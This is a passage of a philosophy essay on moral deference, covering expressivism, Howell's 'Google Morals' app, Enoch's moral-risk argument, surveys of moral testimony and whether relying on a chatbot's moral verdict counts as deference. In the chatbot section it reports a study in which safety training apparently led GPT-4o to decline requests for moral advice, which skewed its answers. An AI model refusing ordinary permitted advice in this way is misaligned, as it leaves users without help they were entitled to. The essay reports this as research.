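Even if sentiment is the common source, this supports expressivism only against some of its rivals. A realist-sentimentalist can extend her view to beauty by saying that to judge a painting beautiful is to believe that it merits a certain pleasure, and can say the same of what merits love, disgust or shame. She and the expressivist should therefore expect deference to seem odd on the same subjects, and they have the same reason to exclude the meaning of "soñoliento". Fletcher develops the extension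 beyond morality in this cognitivist form, on the grounds that it is the hardest version to defend, and says that expressivists and hybrid theorists can adapt it.

The pattern counts somewhat against realists who see no close connection between evaluative judgment and feeling. They can explain unease about moral deference by a moral norm, but they would need other explanations for beauty and for a person's own good. Other things being equal, a single explanation for all of these is preferable. How much this matters depends on how well explanations like Nguyen's and Bräuer's succeed, since no realist has reason to reject them.

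People easily form beliefs on testimony, which seems to favor realist-sentimentalists over expressivists. The realists can say that a woman with no ear for music who is told that a quartet is beautiful fully believes it, and merely lacks the pleasure the quartet merits. An expressivist who identifies the belief with the pleasure has to say that she does not really believe it, even though she is certain of it, recommends the concert to her friends, and thinks she is missing something.

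Hybrid theories avoid this problem. Briesen (2023), in *The Acquaintance Inference and Hybrid Expressivism*, uses one to explain why it is odd to praise a film one hasn't seen, and Franzén allows that a speaker who calls a film beautiful might both assert that it has some property and express a feeling about it. The woman could then learn from the critics that the film has the property and still lack the feeling. But a hybrid theorist who says this accepts that part of what people mean by "beautiful" is a matter of ordinary belief, which one person can pass on to another. If "wrong" works in the same way, Fletcher's explanation can show why a person who defers lacks the feeling, but not why she should hesitate to adopt the belief.

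Wodak extends his argument about disapproval to approval of beauty. In one of his examples, a reliable speaker named Kiara says the song "Azz Everywhere" is beautiful, and her listener approves of it. If Kiara has given the listener a good reason to approve, Wodak's objection to Fletcher's explanation applies to beauty as well as wrongness, and to both the expressivist and the realist-sentimentalist versions of that explanation.

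## What a perfectly reliable moral adviser would show

People may be wary of moral testimony simply because they doubt that the speaker judges moral questions well. A thought experiment can set this doubt aside by stipulating that the adviser is reliable and that the person who defers knows it. If deferring still seems odd, something else must explain why.

### Google Morals and the perfect-advice app

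In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as Google Maps gives directions. The user types in a question, such as whether the pleasure of eating a steak outweighs the animal's suffering, and gets an answer, often just "yes" or "no". Howell is happy to depend on his phone to find his way around New York but thinks something is wrong with depending on it for moral beliefs.

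Howell assumes that moral judgments can be true and are made true by something other than the judge's state of mind, that quite a few people know the truth about a broad range of moral questions, and that users of the app know it is reliable. He does not require that the app never make a mistake, but one can strengthen the case by supposing that it never does.

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the sustainability scientist Thomas Seager discussed a similar idea in *Slate* in 2012. According to the Ira A. Fulton Schools of Engineering's *Are smart phone apps influencing our humanity?* (2012), they began with apps that already influenced people's choices and strengthened their motivation, and speculated that phones would soon become "digital Jiminy Crickets", after the insect that acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Such an app is a perfect adviser only if we also assume that its advice is always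 right. Even then it differs from Google Morals, because it is designed to guide behavior, and a user could follow it without forming any moral judgment.

Howell distinguishes deference in action from deference in belief. He defers only in action if he wears the shirt his wife recommends without believing that it looks best, and in belief if he comes to believe that it looks best because she says so. His explanation of the unease about moral deference concerns deference in belief. So does the dispute about expressivism, since someone who merely does as her phone tells her has not adopted anyone's moral judgment.

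### What the assumption of reliability removes

McGrath's suggestion that people have trouble identifying moral experts cannot explain unease about Google Morals, because its users know that it is reliable. Howell also rules out the fear that advisers might lie. If a brain scanner showed what another person really thinks about a moral question, she would have no chance to deceive anyone, but he thinks that adopting her view would still be problematic.

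In another of his cases, a man with amnesia learns what he used to believe. If he learns that he believed his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it now. But if he has also forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems problematic for him to readopt that view, even if he has no reason to think he was a poor judge before he lost his memory.

However, readers may find it hard to stop doubting an adviser whom a story stipulates to be reliable. Howell reports a suggestion from Mark Heller about a woman who happens to defer to an expert on a moral question. Readers know that the question is controversial and that they could not identify the expert themselves, and this may affect how they react to her. Howell replies that her deference still seems problematic once we stipulate that her adviser is an expert. But if Heller is right, readers keep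 doubting the adviser whatever the story stipulates, so their continued unease does not show that they have accepted the stipulation. It may be especially hard to imagine a search engine that is always right about euthanasia.

Some philosophers feel no unease about moral deference once they stipulate that the adviser is known to be reliable. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, describes a man whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview. The man could let his cousin sleep on the floor of his tiny apartment, pay for a hotel or ask a friend with more room to help. He cannot tell whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of such questions. She says it does not, and he accepts this simply because she is reliable. Sreenivasan sees no good objection to this. He thinks it is fair to stipulate that the man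 knows whom to ask, because the question is whether moral deference is objectionable when it is possible.

Howell and Sreenivasan may disagree less than they seem to. Howell calls deference derivative if the adviser works out what follows from values the person already holds. For example, someone who values both honesty and honoring his parents might ask a priest whether to lie when they ask if they were good parents. Deference is foundational if the person adopts a new value that does not follow from his others. Howell finds this kind the most troubling. The man with the visiting cousin already wants to be generous, so his deference is probably derivative. Sreenivasan's view would face a harder test if the man cared nothing for generosity and came to believe, on Gina's word, that it mattered.

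### Howell's explanation from virtue

Several of Howell's characters suggest that users of Google Morals lack something besides moral understanding. Urkel has mastered moral theory and can work out what any set of principles implies, but he has no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and reasons flawlessly from the answers. He can explain his verdicts as well as anyone can, yet he seems seriously deficient. Ursula has no moral theory and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should. When she needs a theoretical reason for what she does, she defers to someone else, and Howell still finds her admirable.

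Alastair is a skilled ethicist with strong intuitions, but a subtle error has led him to false conclusions. Because they are false, he cannot understand why they are true, but he does not seem to have the failing of people who defer.

Howell thinks that Urkel lacks virtue, which Ursula largely has. On his roughly Aristotelian view, a virtue is a lasting disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways that support one another. A generous woman gives money away, feels good about giving it and believes that she should give it. Someone who learns from an app that strangers' needs matter as much as her own acquires only the belief, and may still feel a selfish pang whenever she gives. Howell compares her to someone who cares little for opera and accepts on a knowledgeable friend's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work. He can believe this without any desire to listen to it.

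Howell describes five ways in which deference can involve a lack of virtue:

1. The need to ask may show that the user lacks a virtue already. If she has to look up whether suffering is bad, she presumably does not feel about suffering as other people do. Not knowing the way from New York to Boston shows nothing of the kind.
2. If she does have the virtue, her belief and her action do not come from it.
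3. If she does not have it, she may still end up with a good person's belief and do what a good person would do.
4. The belief may not fit with her other beliefs, and she may be unable to apply it to new cases.
5. Because she lacks the feelings and reasons that usually go with the belief, she may find it harder to develop the virtue later.

Not every case involves all five. Gary, another of Howell's characters, distrusts his own intuitions and consults the app about every moral question he can. He has one important virtue, since he wants his moral beliefs to be right and is good at making them so. But if he gives money away because the app told him to, his action reflects this virtue rather than generosity.

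The explanation fits the cases where moral deference troubles nobody. People cannot expect a small child to reach certain moral truths except by deference, and parents mostly shape her by encouraging some behavior and discouraging the rest. They would be disappointed if she grew up and still believed that stealing was wrong only because they had said so. The explanation also doesn't imply that people should refuse to use the app. A psychopath who could learn from it not to hurt people clearly should use it, although he would still lack a good person's feelings about suffering.

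But part of the explanation is true almost by definition. Howell counts a belief as deferential only while another person's belief sustains it. If Gary accepts an answer today and next year comes to see and feel why it is right, he has stopped deferring. So we should expect deferential beliefs to stay isolated from a person's character. Whether people who start by consulting the app are less likely to become virtuous is a separate question. They may be more likely to, as a beginner at chess may improve by looking up good moves and then working out why they are good. Unlike the first three, Howell's fifth point therefore needs evidence about what users go on to do.

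### Enoch's argument from moral risk

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* (2014) that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even obligatory. People have a duty to minimize their risk of acting wrongly, at least if other things are equal, so someone who can reduce this risk by following a better judge should do so.

Suppose a hospital administrator makes 100 decisions a year that could wrong a patient, and gets 20 of them wrong if she relies on her own judgment. An adviser would get 5 wrong. If each mistake wrongs one patient, she would wrong 15 fewer patients by always following the adviser, and none by following an infallible app. Those 15 patients would have a serious complaint if she had ignored the adviser because she wanted her decisions to express her own character, even if her mistakes came from beliefs and feelings that fitted well together.

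Following a more reliable adviser can still cause more harm if his errors are worse. If she would make 20 errors that each do one unit of harm, and the adviser would make five that each do five units, following him causes 25 units of harm, compared with 20 if she decides alone. An infallible app removes this complication too, which makes the case for deference as strong as it can be.

The argument does not always require her to defer about everything. Suppose that 60 of the decisions are easy, and that she gets only one of these wrong but 19 of the other 40. The adviser gets one of the easy decisions wrong and four of the hard ones. If she consults him only about the hard ones, she makes 1 + 4 = 5 errors, the same number as if she always followed him, and she still makes most of her decisions herself. With the infallible app, however, she can avoid one more error by checking the easy decisions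 too.

Howell can accept all of this. He says deferring may almost always be the right thing to do, because the risk of acting wrongly outweighs the value of judging for oneself. He claims only that it would have been better if the administrator could have reached the same knowledge without deferring. Enoch also thinks there is something "fishy" about moral deference even when it is justified, but he explains this by the emotions that go with moral judgments.

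He argues that these emotions are roughly about what is right or wrong *de re* rather than *de dicto*. The administrator cares about rightness *de dicto* if she wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, and *de re* if she wants to spare a patient pain and that is what makes her decision right. When the app tells her only that she ought to stop a treatment, she learns which decision is right, but the app gives her nothing like the patient's pain to care about.

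This distinction suggests an answer to Howell's argument that people who defer need not act for the wrong reasons. Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which Howell considers the right reason. Enoch could reply that Sally may care about avoiding wrongdoing without caring about what makes lying wrong, such as the way it treats the person who hears the lie.

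Enoch thinks the unease about moral deference is an instance of a more general unease about relying on opaque evidence in moral matters. Presumably evidence is opaque if it indicates that an act is wrong without showing what makes it wrong. The brain scan and the amnesiac's old opinion are opaque, although neither involves testimony. Google Morals' answers would be opaque however reliable the app was, so Enoch can explain why perfect reliability does not remove the unease.

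### What "infallible" means to an expressivist

Howell assumes that moral truth does not depend on the state of mind of the person judging. An expressivist who discusses his example has to say what it means for the app to always be right. On the quasi-realist account, someone who calls an adviser reliable endorses the way the adviser reaches moral judgments. Someone who calls the app infallible would then endorse adopting every answer it could give, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

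Suppose Nora, the quasi-realist who thinks that only human beings matter morally, calls Google Morals infallible. She then asks about animals and learns from the app that their suffering matters in itself. She is now committed to caring about it. If she says that the app is infallible but may be wrong about animals, her attitudes clash. A realist who said this would contradict himself too, but he could come to call the app infallible in a different way. He has to believe that its answers match the moral facts, which he can do even if he finds many of them repugnant, whereas Nora has to endorse the answers in advance.

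She might do so because the app meets her own standards. Perhaps she thinks it gives the answers she would reach if she were better informed, more imaginative and more coherent. On this reading, she cannot coherently doubt the app while she considers it infallible, but its authority comes from standards she already has. If she is still uneasy, it cannot be because she suspects that the app reflects values she would never accept. It might be because she does not yet have the feelings to which she is committed, as Fletcher's explanation suggests, or because the new judgment is isolated from the rest of her character, as Howell thinks. Her unease therefore does not favor either explanation.

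On this reading, if Egan is right, Nora also cannot suppose that the app has corrected a view of hers that no improvement would change. Lenman reports Blackburn's reply that Egan confuses two claims. One is that a view is true if no improvement would undermine it. The other is that it is true if nothing the person would *recognize* as an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts only the first. Nora could then say that the app's answer about animals would survive every improvement, even though she would not recognize some of them as improvements. But "improvement" is an evaluative word, so in saying this she still endorses the answer, though she cannot say why it deserves her endorsement. Lenman doubts that Blackburn's distinction fully removes the worry.

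Alternatively, "infallible" might mean that the app's answers match moral facts that are independent of everyone's attitudes, as a perfect thermometer's readings match the temperature. The example would then assume a strong form of realism. Lenman describes Allan Gibbard's distinction between vast realism, which treats moral judgments as indicators of such independent facts, and tempered realism, which has standards for when to trust a moral judgment but does not fully treat it as an indicator of anything independent. Gibbard thinks a quasi-realist should imitate only tempered realism. If he is right, a quasi-realist can use Google Morals as an example of an adviser who meets the highest standards for trust, but not as an example of one whose answers perfectly indicate independent moral facts.

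Suppose people accept, for the sake of argument, that the app tracks moral facts as a thermometer tracks temperature, and they are still uneasy about it. Their unease can't then come from thinking there is no moral truth for a user to acquire. This counts against the No-Truth Account, but only if people really manage to suppose that there are moral facts. It does not count against Fletcher's explanation in the same way, because imagining that there are moral facts does not change what state of mind a moral judgment is. If moral judgments are in fact sentiments, people may still find it hard to imagine forming one because of an answer on a phone. But their unease would not be evidence against realism either, since Howell's and Enoch's explanations are both consistent with realism and both lead us to expect the unease.

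### Testing the attitude explanation against Howell's

The attitude explanation and Howell's explanation both imply that people will be uneasy about deferring to a perfectly reliable adviser, because neither appeals to unreliability. That unease alone is therefore not evidence for one over the other. Howell's characters do not settle the matter either. Urkel lacks moral feelings and Ursula has them, so Fletcher can also explain why only Urkel seems deficient. Howell thinks that a person who defers lacks feelings and other noncognitive attitudes, among other things, but still has a moral belief and perhaps moral knowledge. An expressivist who identifies moral judgments with sentiments has to say that this person has not yet made the moral judgment.

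A change to the example helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose that when Google Morals answers that eating meat is wrong, it also stimulates the user's brain so that she becomes indignant about eating meat. Most people would probably find this version more disturbing. If they were uneasy about the original because attitudes are hard to acquire from someone else, this version should trouble them less, since the user now has the attitude. Howell can explain their reaction by pointing out that her indignation does not come from any concern for animals or connect with her other beliefs, and that she cannot say what she is indignant about. Fletcher might reply that the app has caused her indignation without giving her a rational basis for it. That is consistent with his thesis, but it means that people object to how she acquired the attitude, and not merely to how hard it is to acquire.

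The timing of the unease also seems to favor Howell's explanation in some cases. Suppose someone asks the app whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, and her phone loses its signal before the answer arrives. She already seems alarming, though she has not adopted any judgment. Howell can say that her need to ask reveals a lack of virtue. An expressivist can agree that she lacks an attitude that decent people have, but that lack has nothing to do with whether attitudes pass from one person to another. The point does not extend to difficult questions, because someone who asks about the death penalty may find the arguments evenly balanced, and we could infer little about her character from her question.

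The attitude explanation has an advantage if people's main reaction is disbelief. If a friend gives Google Morals as her only reason for opposing euthanasia, people may doubt that she really opposes it, as Fletcher would expect, even if they accept that the app is never wrong. Howell allows that she may know euthanasia is wrong, so he has more difficulty explaining why anyone would doubt that she believes it. He could answer that people judge someone's moral beliefs partly by her feelings and actions, and that the friend has shown neither. Realists can give that answer, but it comes close to conceding that feelings are part of what people look for in a moral judgment.

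So the surviving unease supports the attitude explanation over Howell's only to the extent that people doubt the user has really adopted the view. Insofar as they accept that she has and think less of her for it, the unease supports Howell's explanation instead. Philosophers who write about Google Morals mostly describe the second reaction. Howell, for example, says that something is wrong, or at least less than ideal, with people who would simply defer to the app, but he does not suggest that they would fail to believe its answers.

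## Whether people who resist moral testimony are antirealists

Emotivists say that people are uneasy about pure moral deference because they sense that it cannot give them a true judgment. This explanation is most plausible for people who already doubt that there are moral truths. Hyun builds on this point to object to every antirealist explanation of the unease. His objection depends partly on what people who feel the unease believe about morality, which researchers can find out by asking them.

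### Hyun's dilemma

Some antirealist views imply that something is wrong with pure moral deference. Emotivism, for instance, implies that it is pointless. Hyun argues as follows:

1. Either everyone who feels the unease believes some antirealist view of this kind, or not everyone does.
2. If everyone does, realists can explain the unease by that belief.
3. If not everyone does, antirealists cannot explain the unease of those who don't.
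4. So either realists have a good explanation of the unease or antirealists lack one.

The Rebutting Puzzle fails either way, because it requires that antirealists have a good explanation and that realists lack one.

To support the second step, Hyun describes Alice, who is nervous about driving her car because she thinks it will explode. Her belief explains her nervousness even if it is false. A realist can similarly say that an emotivist dislikes moral deference because she believes, wrongly, that it is pointless.

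To support the third step, Hyun imagines that the milk in his refrigerator has gone sour but he has not seen or tasted it for days. If he doesn't want to drink it today, its sourness is unlikely to be the reason. Likewise, if moral deference is pointless because no moral judgment is true, its pointlessness does not explain why a convinced realist dislikes it, since she has not noticed that it is pointless.

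Not everyone who feels the unease is an antirealist. Enoch, for example, is a realist who finds moral deference fishy. Hyun also makes the strong assumption that a good explanation must cover everyone who feels the unease. He thinks people object to different cases of deference because of different flaws, so an antirealist might reasonably claim to explain only some people's unease. But Hyun's argument doesn't need the assumption. Suppose that 60 out of 100 uneasy people believe an antirealist view that implies deference is flawed. A realist can explain their unease by their belief about as well as an antirealist can. To gain an advantage, the antirealist has to explain the unease of the other 40, and according to the third step, she cannot.

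### Noticing a difficulty without a theory of it

An expressivist can agree with Hyun about the milk in the refrigerator. But someone who takes a sip will spit it out because it tastes wrong, even if she has no idea what has happened to it. Speakers reject ungrammatical sentences in much the same way, and can do so even if they hold a false theory of grammar. Someone who learned at school that a sentence must not end with a preposition will still find "Who did you give it to?" natural.

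If moral judgments are sentiments, so are a realist's, although she thinks they are beliefs. Suppose she hears that a colleague's cousin did something immoral and tries to condemn him on that basis. According to her theory, this should be as easy as learning an address, but she finds nothing to be indignant about. That experience may make deference seem odd to her, even when she imagines someone else deferring.

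Hyun's third step therefore need not rule out Fletcher's explanation. It also need not rule out the suggestion that a judgment formed on testimony is incomplete until the person forms the corresponding attitude, or the explanation available to Gibbard, that a person's feelings don't match the norms she has accepted. People can notice that they don't feel what they say they should feel, whatever they think a moral judgment is.

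Defenders of the No-Truth Account can't use this reply. On their account, a judgment someone reaches by reflection is no truer than one she takes from a friend, so she has no difference to notice. If competent speakers tacitly know that moral sentences are neither true nor false, as an emotivist might say, they should also find it odd to ask whether it is true that eating meat is wrong, yet people often ask such questions. The explanation that there is no moral knowledge to pass on has the same weakness, at least when it rests on the absence of moral truth.

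The comparison with grammar shows only that Fletcher's explanation could be right about realists. To support it, an expressivist needs evidence about how people react to moral deference. If the explanation is right, realists and antirealists should be about equally uneasy, because their sentiments should be equally hard to form on someone else's word. Finding that people who believe in moral facts are much more comfortable with moral deference would count against it.

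### Experiments on trust in moral testimony

In October 2016, Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, surveyed 301 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. He randomly assigned them to questions about morality, size or beauty. Those in the moral group imagined a friend telling them that a particular action was immoral without describing it, much as in the case of the colleague's cousin. They rated whether it was legitimate to rely solely on the friend's word, and whether someone who did so would know that the action was immoral. They also answered the same questions about firsthand experience. The other groups considered whether a painting was large or beautiful.

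On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' average rating for knowledge based on a friend's word was 47 for size, −22 for morality and −38 for beauty. For knowledge based on firsthand experience, the averages were 46 for size, 37 for morality and 53 for beauty. So participants tended to accept that a friend could give them knowledge of a painting's size, but tended to deny that he could give them moral knowledge.

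The legitimacy ratings are harder to interpret. On average, participants rated relying on a friend's word at −32 for morality and −1 for size. But they also rated firsthand experience lower for morality than for size (31 against 47), and Andow found no statistically significant evidence that the gap between testimony and experience was larger for morality. He also didn't tell participants how reliable the friend was. They may have assumed that anyone can see whether a painting is large, but that many people are poor judges of right and wrong.

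Andow thinks the knowledge ratings challenge Blanchard's claim that people find a moral fault in deference rather than an epistemic one. But he allows that participants may not distinguish moral knowledge from moral understanding. If they don't, a defender of Hills could say that they were really denying that a friend's word gives understanding.

Participants also estimated how often people disagree about such matters, and how often they lie or pretend to be good judges. Perceived disagreement statistically accounted for about 36 percent of the difference in legitimacy ratings between moral and descriptive testimony, and perceived deception for about 35 percent. These shares may overlap, so they can't simply be added. Neither factor accounted for a significant part of the difference in knowledge ratings.

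Andow also measured the same people's metaethical beliefs. The moral group read about John, who says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who says it is not. They then rated several responses, including that there is no fact of the matter. The descriptive group did the same for a disagreement about whether the Empire State Building is large. On average, the moral group rated the "no fact" response −43 and the descriptive group rated it 19. So the moral group was more inclined to think there was a fact of the matter, although it trusted testimony less. Disbelief in moral facts therefore does not explain the asymmetry Andow found.

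Individuals' metaethical beliefs may have made some difference. Across the moral and descriptive groups, people who were more inclined to see a fact of the matter rated testimony as slightly more legitimate (standardized coefficient of 0.16, p = .04), but they were not significantly more likely to think it gives knowledge. Since Andow ran twelve such analyses, a result this close to the usual threshold is weak evidence.

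His metaethical question also may not capture people's views about morality in general. Someone who thinks that euthanasia is a matter of opinion might still say that Fred is simply right about hitting people. The question can't identify expressivists either, since an expressivist like Blackburn would also say that Fred is right. It seems more informative about beauty. The belief that there is no fact of the matter accounted for about 35 percent of the difference between beauty and size in legitimacy ratings, and 17 percent of the difference in knowledge ratings. Resistance to aesthetic testimony may therefore depend more on such beliefs than resistance to moral testimony does.

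In *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, Brick (2024) tested Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that people dislike moral deference because they value being true to oneself. In her first study, 451 people in the United States read a version of Hills's story about Eleanor, who either accepts her friend's word that eating meat is wrong or thinks it over and reaches the same conclusion. On a five-point scale, participants' feelings toward her averaged 2.86 if she deferred and 3.60 if she thought for herself.

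Brick's second study, with 893 participants, added a comparison with advice on how to cook meat. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, feelings toward Eleanor averaged 4.11 when she deferred about whether eating meat is wrong and 4.81 when she thought it over. When the question was how to cook meat, the average was 4.94 in both cases. Participants therefore felt roughly neutral on average about Eleanor when she deferred on the moral question, a much milder reaction than many philosophers report.

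Participants also agreed less that Eleanor was "being true to herself" if she deferred about the morality of eating meat (3.59, against 5.09 if she thought it over). These ratings statistically accounted for about 70 percent of the difference in feelings toward her. But some people may have called her untrue to herself because they already thought less of her. An expressivist could say that Eleanor seems inauthentic because she lacks the attitude she claims to have, while a realist could say that she seems so because she has let someone else decide part of her moral outlook, which is central to who she is.

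The wording of Brick's stories makes the comparison with cooking less reliable. In the moral story, Eleanor asks her friend "rather than thinking further" about the issue, but the cooking story has no such phrase. Participants may have been reacting to this hint of laziness, and might have thought less of a cook described the same way. Brick also did not ask participants about their metaethical beliefs.

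People may also act differently from what they say about deference. *Online Moral Conformity* describes group norms as one consistent influence on moral judgments, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that even unexplained advice from a chatbot can affect them. If unexplained advice easily changes people's moral judgments, forming a judgment on testimony may be less difficult than Fletcher thinks, unless people change their answers but not their sentiments.

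### What people believe about morality

In an influential 2008 study of ordinary people's metaethical views, the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants to consider someone who disagreed with them about a moral statement. According to a review of such methods by Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright, participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was, or that they themselves might be mistaken and the other person correct. Goodwin and Darley took the first answer to indicate objectivism and the other two to indicate subjectivism. This is a poor way to identify realists, because a realist who is unsure about euthanasia should say that she might be mistaken.

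Participants' answers in this research also varied by issue. For instance, they treated the wrongness of robbery as much more objective than the wrongness of abortion. In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, Pölzler (2016) reinterpreted four early studies, including Goodwin and Darley's, and concluded that most people are realists about some moral issues and antirealists about others.

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) used a new method and found that most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought moral truth depends on their own beliefs and on those of their culture. The sample was American and included students, so the result may not hold for people in general. Researchers also disagree about what to call the views they measure. According to Moss and colleagues (2025), some contrast realism with antirealism, others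 absolutism with relativism, and others objectivism with subjectivism, which makes it hard to combine their results.

Even if most people are antirealists, their antirealism may not explain their unease about moral deference. If what is right depends on what one's culture accepts, asking a well-informed neighbor is a sensible way to find out, as it is with etiquette. People who think moral truth depends on their own beliefs have more reason to be suspicious of deference. But they still think there are moral truths, so they have no reason to accept the No-Truth Account.

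Philosophers seem to be more sympathetic to realism. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 62 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26 percent toward antirealism. About 69 percent favored cognitivism about moral judgment and 21 percent noncognitivism. These figures don't directly measure who feels the unease. But if philosophers who write about moral deference resemble the rest of the profession, and most of them find something off-putting about it, then many uneasy philosophers must be realists. In that case, Hyun's third step matters a great deal, at least for philosophers.

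Belief in moral facts might even make people less willing to defer. In *Moral tribalism and its discontents*, Johnson and Rodrigues (2020) found that consumers were less convinced by product experts who did not share their moral values, because they considered such experts less competent. The effect was strongest among people who believed most firmly in objective moral truth. The experts recommended products such as books and electronics, so the finding does not concern moral testimony. But a realist who thinks that eating meat is clearly permissible may likewise conclude that anyone who says otherwise is a bad judge of moral questions.

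### A test of the competing explanations

There does not appear to be any study that measures both unease about pure moral deference and metaethical belief in the same people across a range of moral questions. Andow comes closest, but his metaethical measure for morality relies on a single, extreme example. A better study could proceed as follows:

1. Researchers pair moral claims with non-moral ones that people consider equally controversial, equally hard to check and equally likely to attract dishonest advice. For the moral claims, they could use everyday dilemmas like those in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which range from choosing a gift to reporting suspected wrongdoing.
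2. Participants read about someone who has all the relevant non-moral facts and no settled opinion, and who accepts the word of a friend with a good record on such questions. The wording is the same for both kinds of claim.
3. Participants say whether the person has really adopted the friend's view, and separately whether they think less of her for deferring.
4. In another session, they say whether there is an objective truth about each moral claim, and whether someone who felt nothing about the matter could really believe the claim.

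In some versions of the story, the person who defers later becomes indignant about the act but still cannot say why it is wrong. In others, she learns to say why it is wrong but still feels nothing about it. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it fully accounts for the unease.

| Explanation of the unease | Are realists as uneasy as antirealists? | Does the asymmetry remain once the claims match? | Which later change reduces the unease more? |
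|---|---|---|---|
| People believe an antirealist view on which deference is flawed | No, they are less uneasy | Yes, among people who hold such a view | Neither |
| Moral sentiments are hard to form on testimony (Fletcher) | Yes | Yes | She becomes indignant |
| Adults should understand why acts are wrong (Hills) | Yes | Yes | She learns to explain why |
| Moral questions attract more disagreement and deception (Andow) | Yes | No | Neither |

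Since most people seem to be realists about only some issues, researchers could also compare each participant's reactions across issues. If antirealist belief explains the unease, someone who thinks there is an objective truth about robbery but not about abortion should mind deferring about robbery less than deferring about abortion. A correlation would not show that antirealism causes the unease, because disliking moral deference may lead people to become antirealists. To test this, researchers could first give some participants an argument for moral realism, then check whether those who are persuaded become more comfortable with deference.

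The study would also have to be large. Three of the four explanations predict no difference between realists and antirealists, and a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. If a quarter of the participants were realists, researchers would need about 465 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and about 1,050 to detect one of 0.2.

If the unease were largely confined to people who believe that moral deference is flawed, realists and antirealists could both explain it by that belief, and it would favor neither side. If realists were as uneasy as antirealists, the No-Truth Account would be in serious difficulty, but Fletcher's explanation would not. Fletcher's explanation would gain real support if participants mostly doubted that the person had adopted her friend's view, and stopped doubting it once she became indignant. Realist-sentimentalists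 could claim some of that support too. *Doubting Deference* raises six worries about drawing any metaethical conclusions from such reactions.

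## Following an AI's moral verdicts

Ines discovers that her friend Daniel has claimed £9,000 in false expenses from the charity where they both volunteer. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks whether she ought to report him. It answers "Yes, you ought to" without explanation, and she comes to judge that she ought to, solely because of that answer. The chatbot has no information about Daniel except what she typed, and nothing is impairing her judgment. If a human friend had given her the same answer under the same conditions, relying on it would be pure moral deference.

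### Five verdicts on Ines

An emotivist would say that Ines has not acquired a moral truth, because there is none to acquire, and would say the same if she had asked a friend. But a friend would have expressed a feeling about fraud, which Ines might have come to share. If the chatbot has no feelings, its answer expresses none, and Ines would be mistaken to take it as disapproval.

A defender of Fletcher's explanation would doubt that Ines has really made the judgment. She may believe that guilt would be fitting if she kept quiet, and still feel only loyalty to Daniel. Like the undecided man in the death penalty case, she already knows the facts. If she was half indignant about them, a "yes" might be enough to lead her to make the judgment. Otherwise, she is likely to waver when she sits down to write to the trustees.

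On a quasi-realist view, Ines has good reason to follow the chatbot's answer if she can endorse forming her moral judgments by deferring to it. When Susan trusted Maya, she knew she was endorsing the judgment of someone who was impartial and noticed small humiliations. Ines probably has little idea how the chatbot produces its answers, so she has only its record to go on.

A realist pessimist who follows Hills can accept that the AI's answer is true, and even that Ines now knows she ought to report Daniel. But Ines would be reporting him because of the AI's answer, and hardly at all because the people the charity helps are losing money.

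A realist optimist sees nothing wrong with this in principle. Like Susan, Ines may be too lenient with a friend, so it may be sensible for her to consult something with no stake in the friendship (though if this is why she asks, her deference is arguably impure). The optimist would want to know whether she has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable. There is some reason for doubt. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave four OpenAI models the trolley problem in different wordings. One of them, GPT-4o, seldom endorsed sacrificing one person to save five when the question began "Should I", but did so 99 percent of the time when it began "Is it morally permissible". These are different questions, and a person could consistently answer yes only to the second. But Himmelreich attributes the difference to safety training, which made the model refuse requests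 for advice, not to a moral principle. Ines also asked for advice, and she can't tell whether anything similar affected the answer she got.

### Whether there is anyone to defer to

Expressivists have mostly discussed speakers who have attitudes to express. A chatbot may be a fluent speaker that has none, which suggests the following argument:

1. To make a moral judgment is to have a conative attitude.
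2. The chatbot has no conative attitudes.
3. So the chatbot has made no moral judgment about what Ines ought to do.
4. To defer is to adopt a judgment because someone else holds it.
5. So Ines has not deferred to the chatbot.

The chatbot's answer can still be meaningful if the argument is right. For an expressivist, "you ought to report him" gets its meaning from the attitude that English speakers use it to express, and it keeps that meaning when a machine prints it. Similarly, passengers understand a recorded apology for a late train even though the machine playing it feels no regret.

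They may also assume that someone at the railway company accepts responsibility for the apology. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that people need this assumption whenever they rely on a machine's "assertions". On their account, a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if someone accepts responsibility for it, because the machine cannot. If they are right, Ines's judgment is unjustified unless someone, perhaps at the company that made the chatbot, accepts responsibility for the claim that she ought to report Daniel.

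This objection applies to AI testimony on every subject, so it does not depend on expressivism. It also seems too strong. If Ines had checked a hundred street addresses from the chatbot and found 99 correct, she could reasonably believe the next one even if nobody accepted responsibility for it. A hiker can likewise trust a compass she finds on the path once she has tested it against a few landmarks.

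Cognitivists face a version of the original argument too. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) points out that future systems might reason about morality without emotions or desires, and concludes that emotivism and its descendants are ill-suited to explaining that reasoning. But Lu adds that these systems might not have beliefs in the human sense either. If a moral judgment is a belief and the chatbot has no beliefs, Ines has no more deferred to it under cognitivism than under expressivism.

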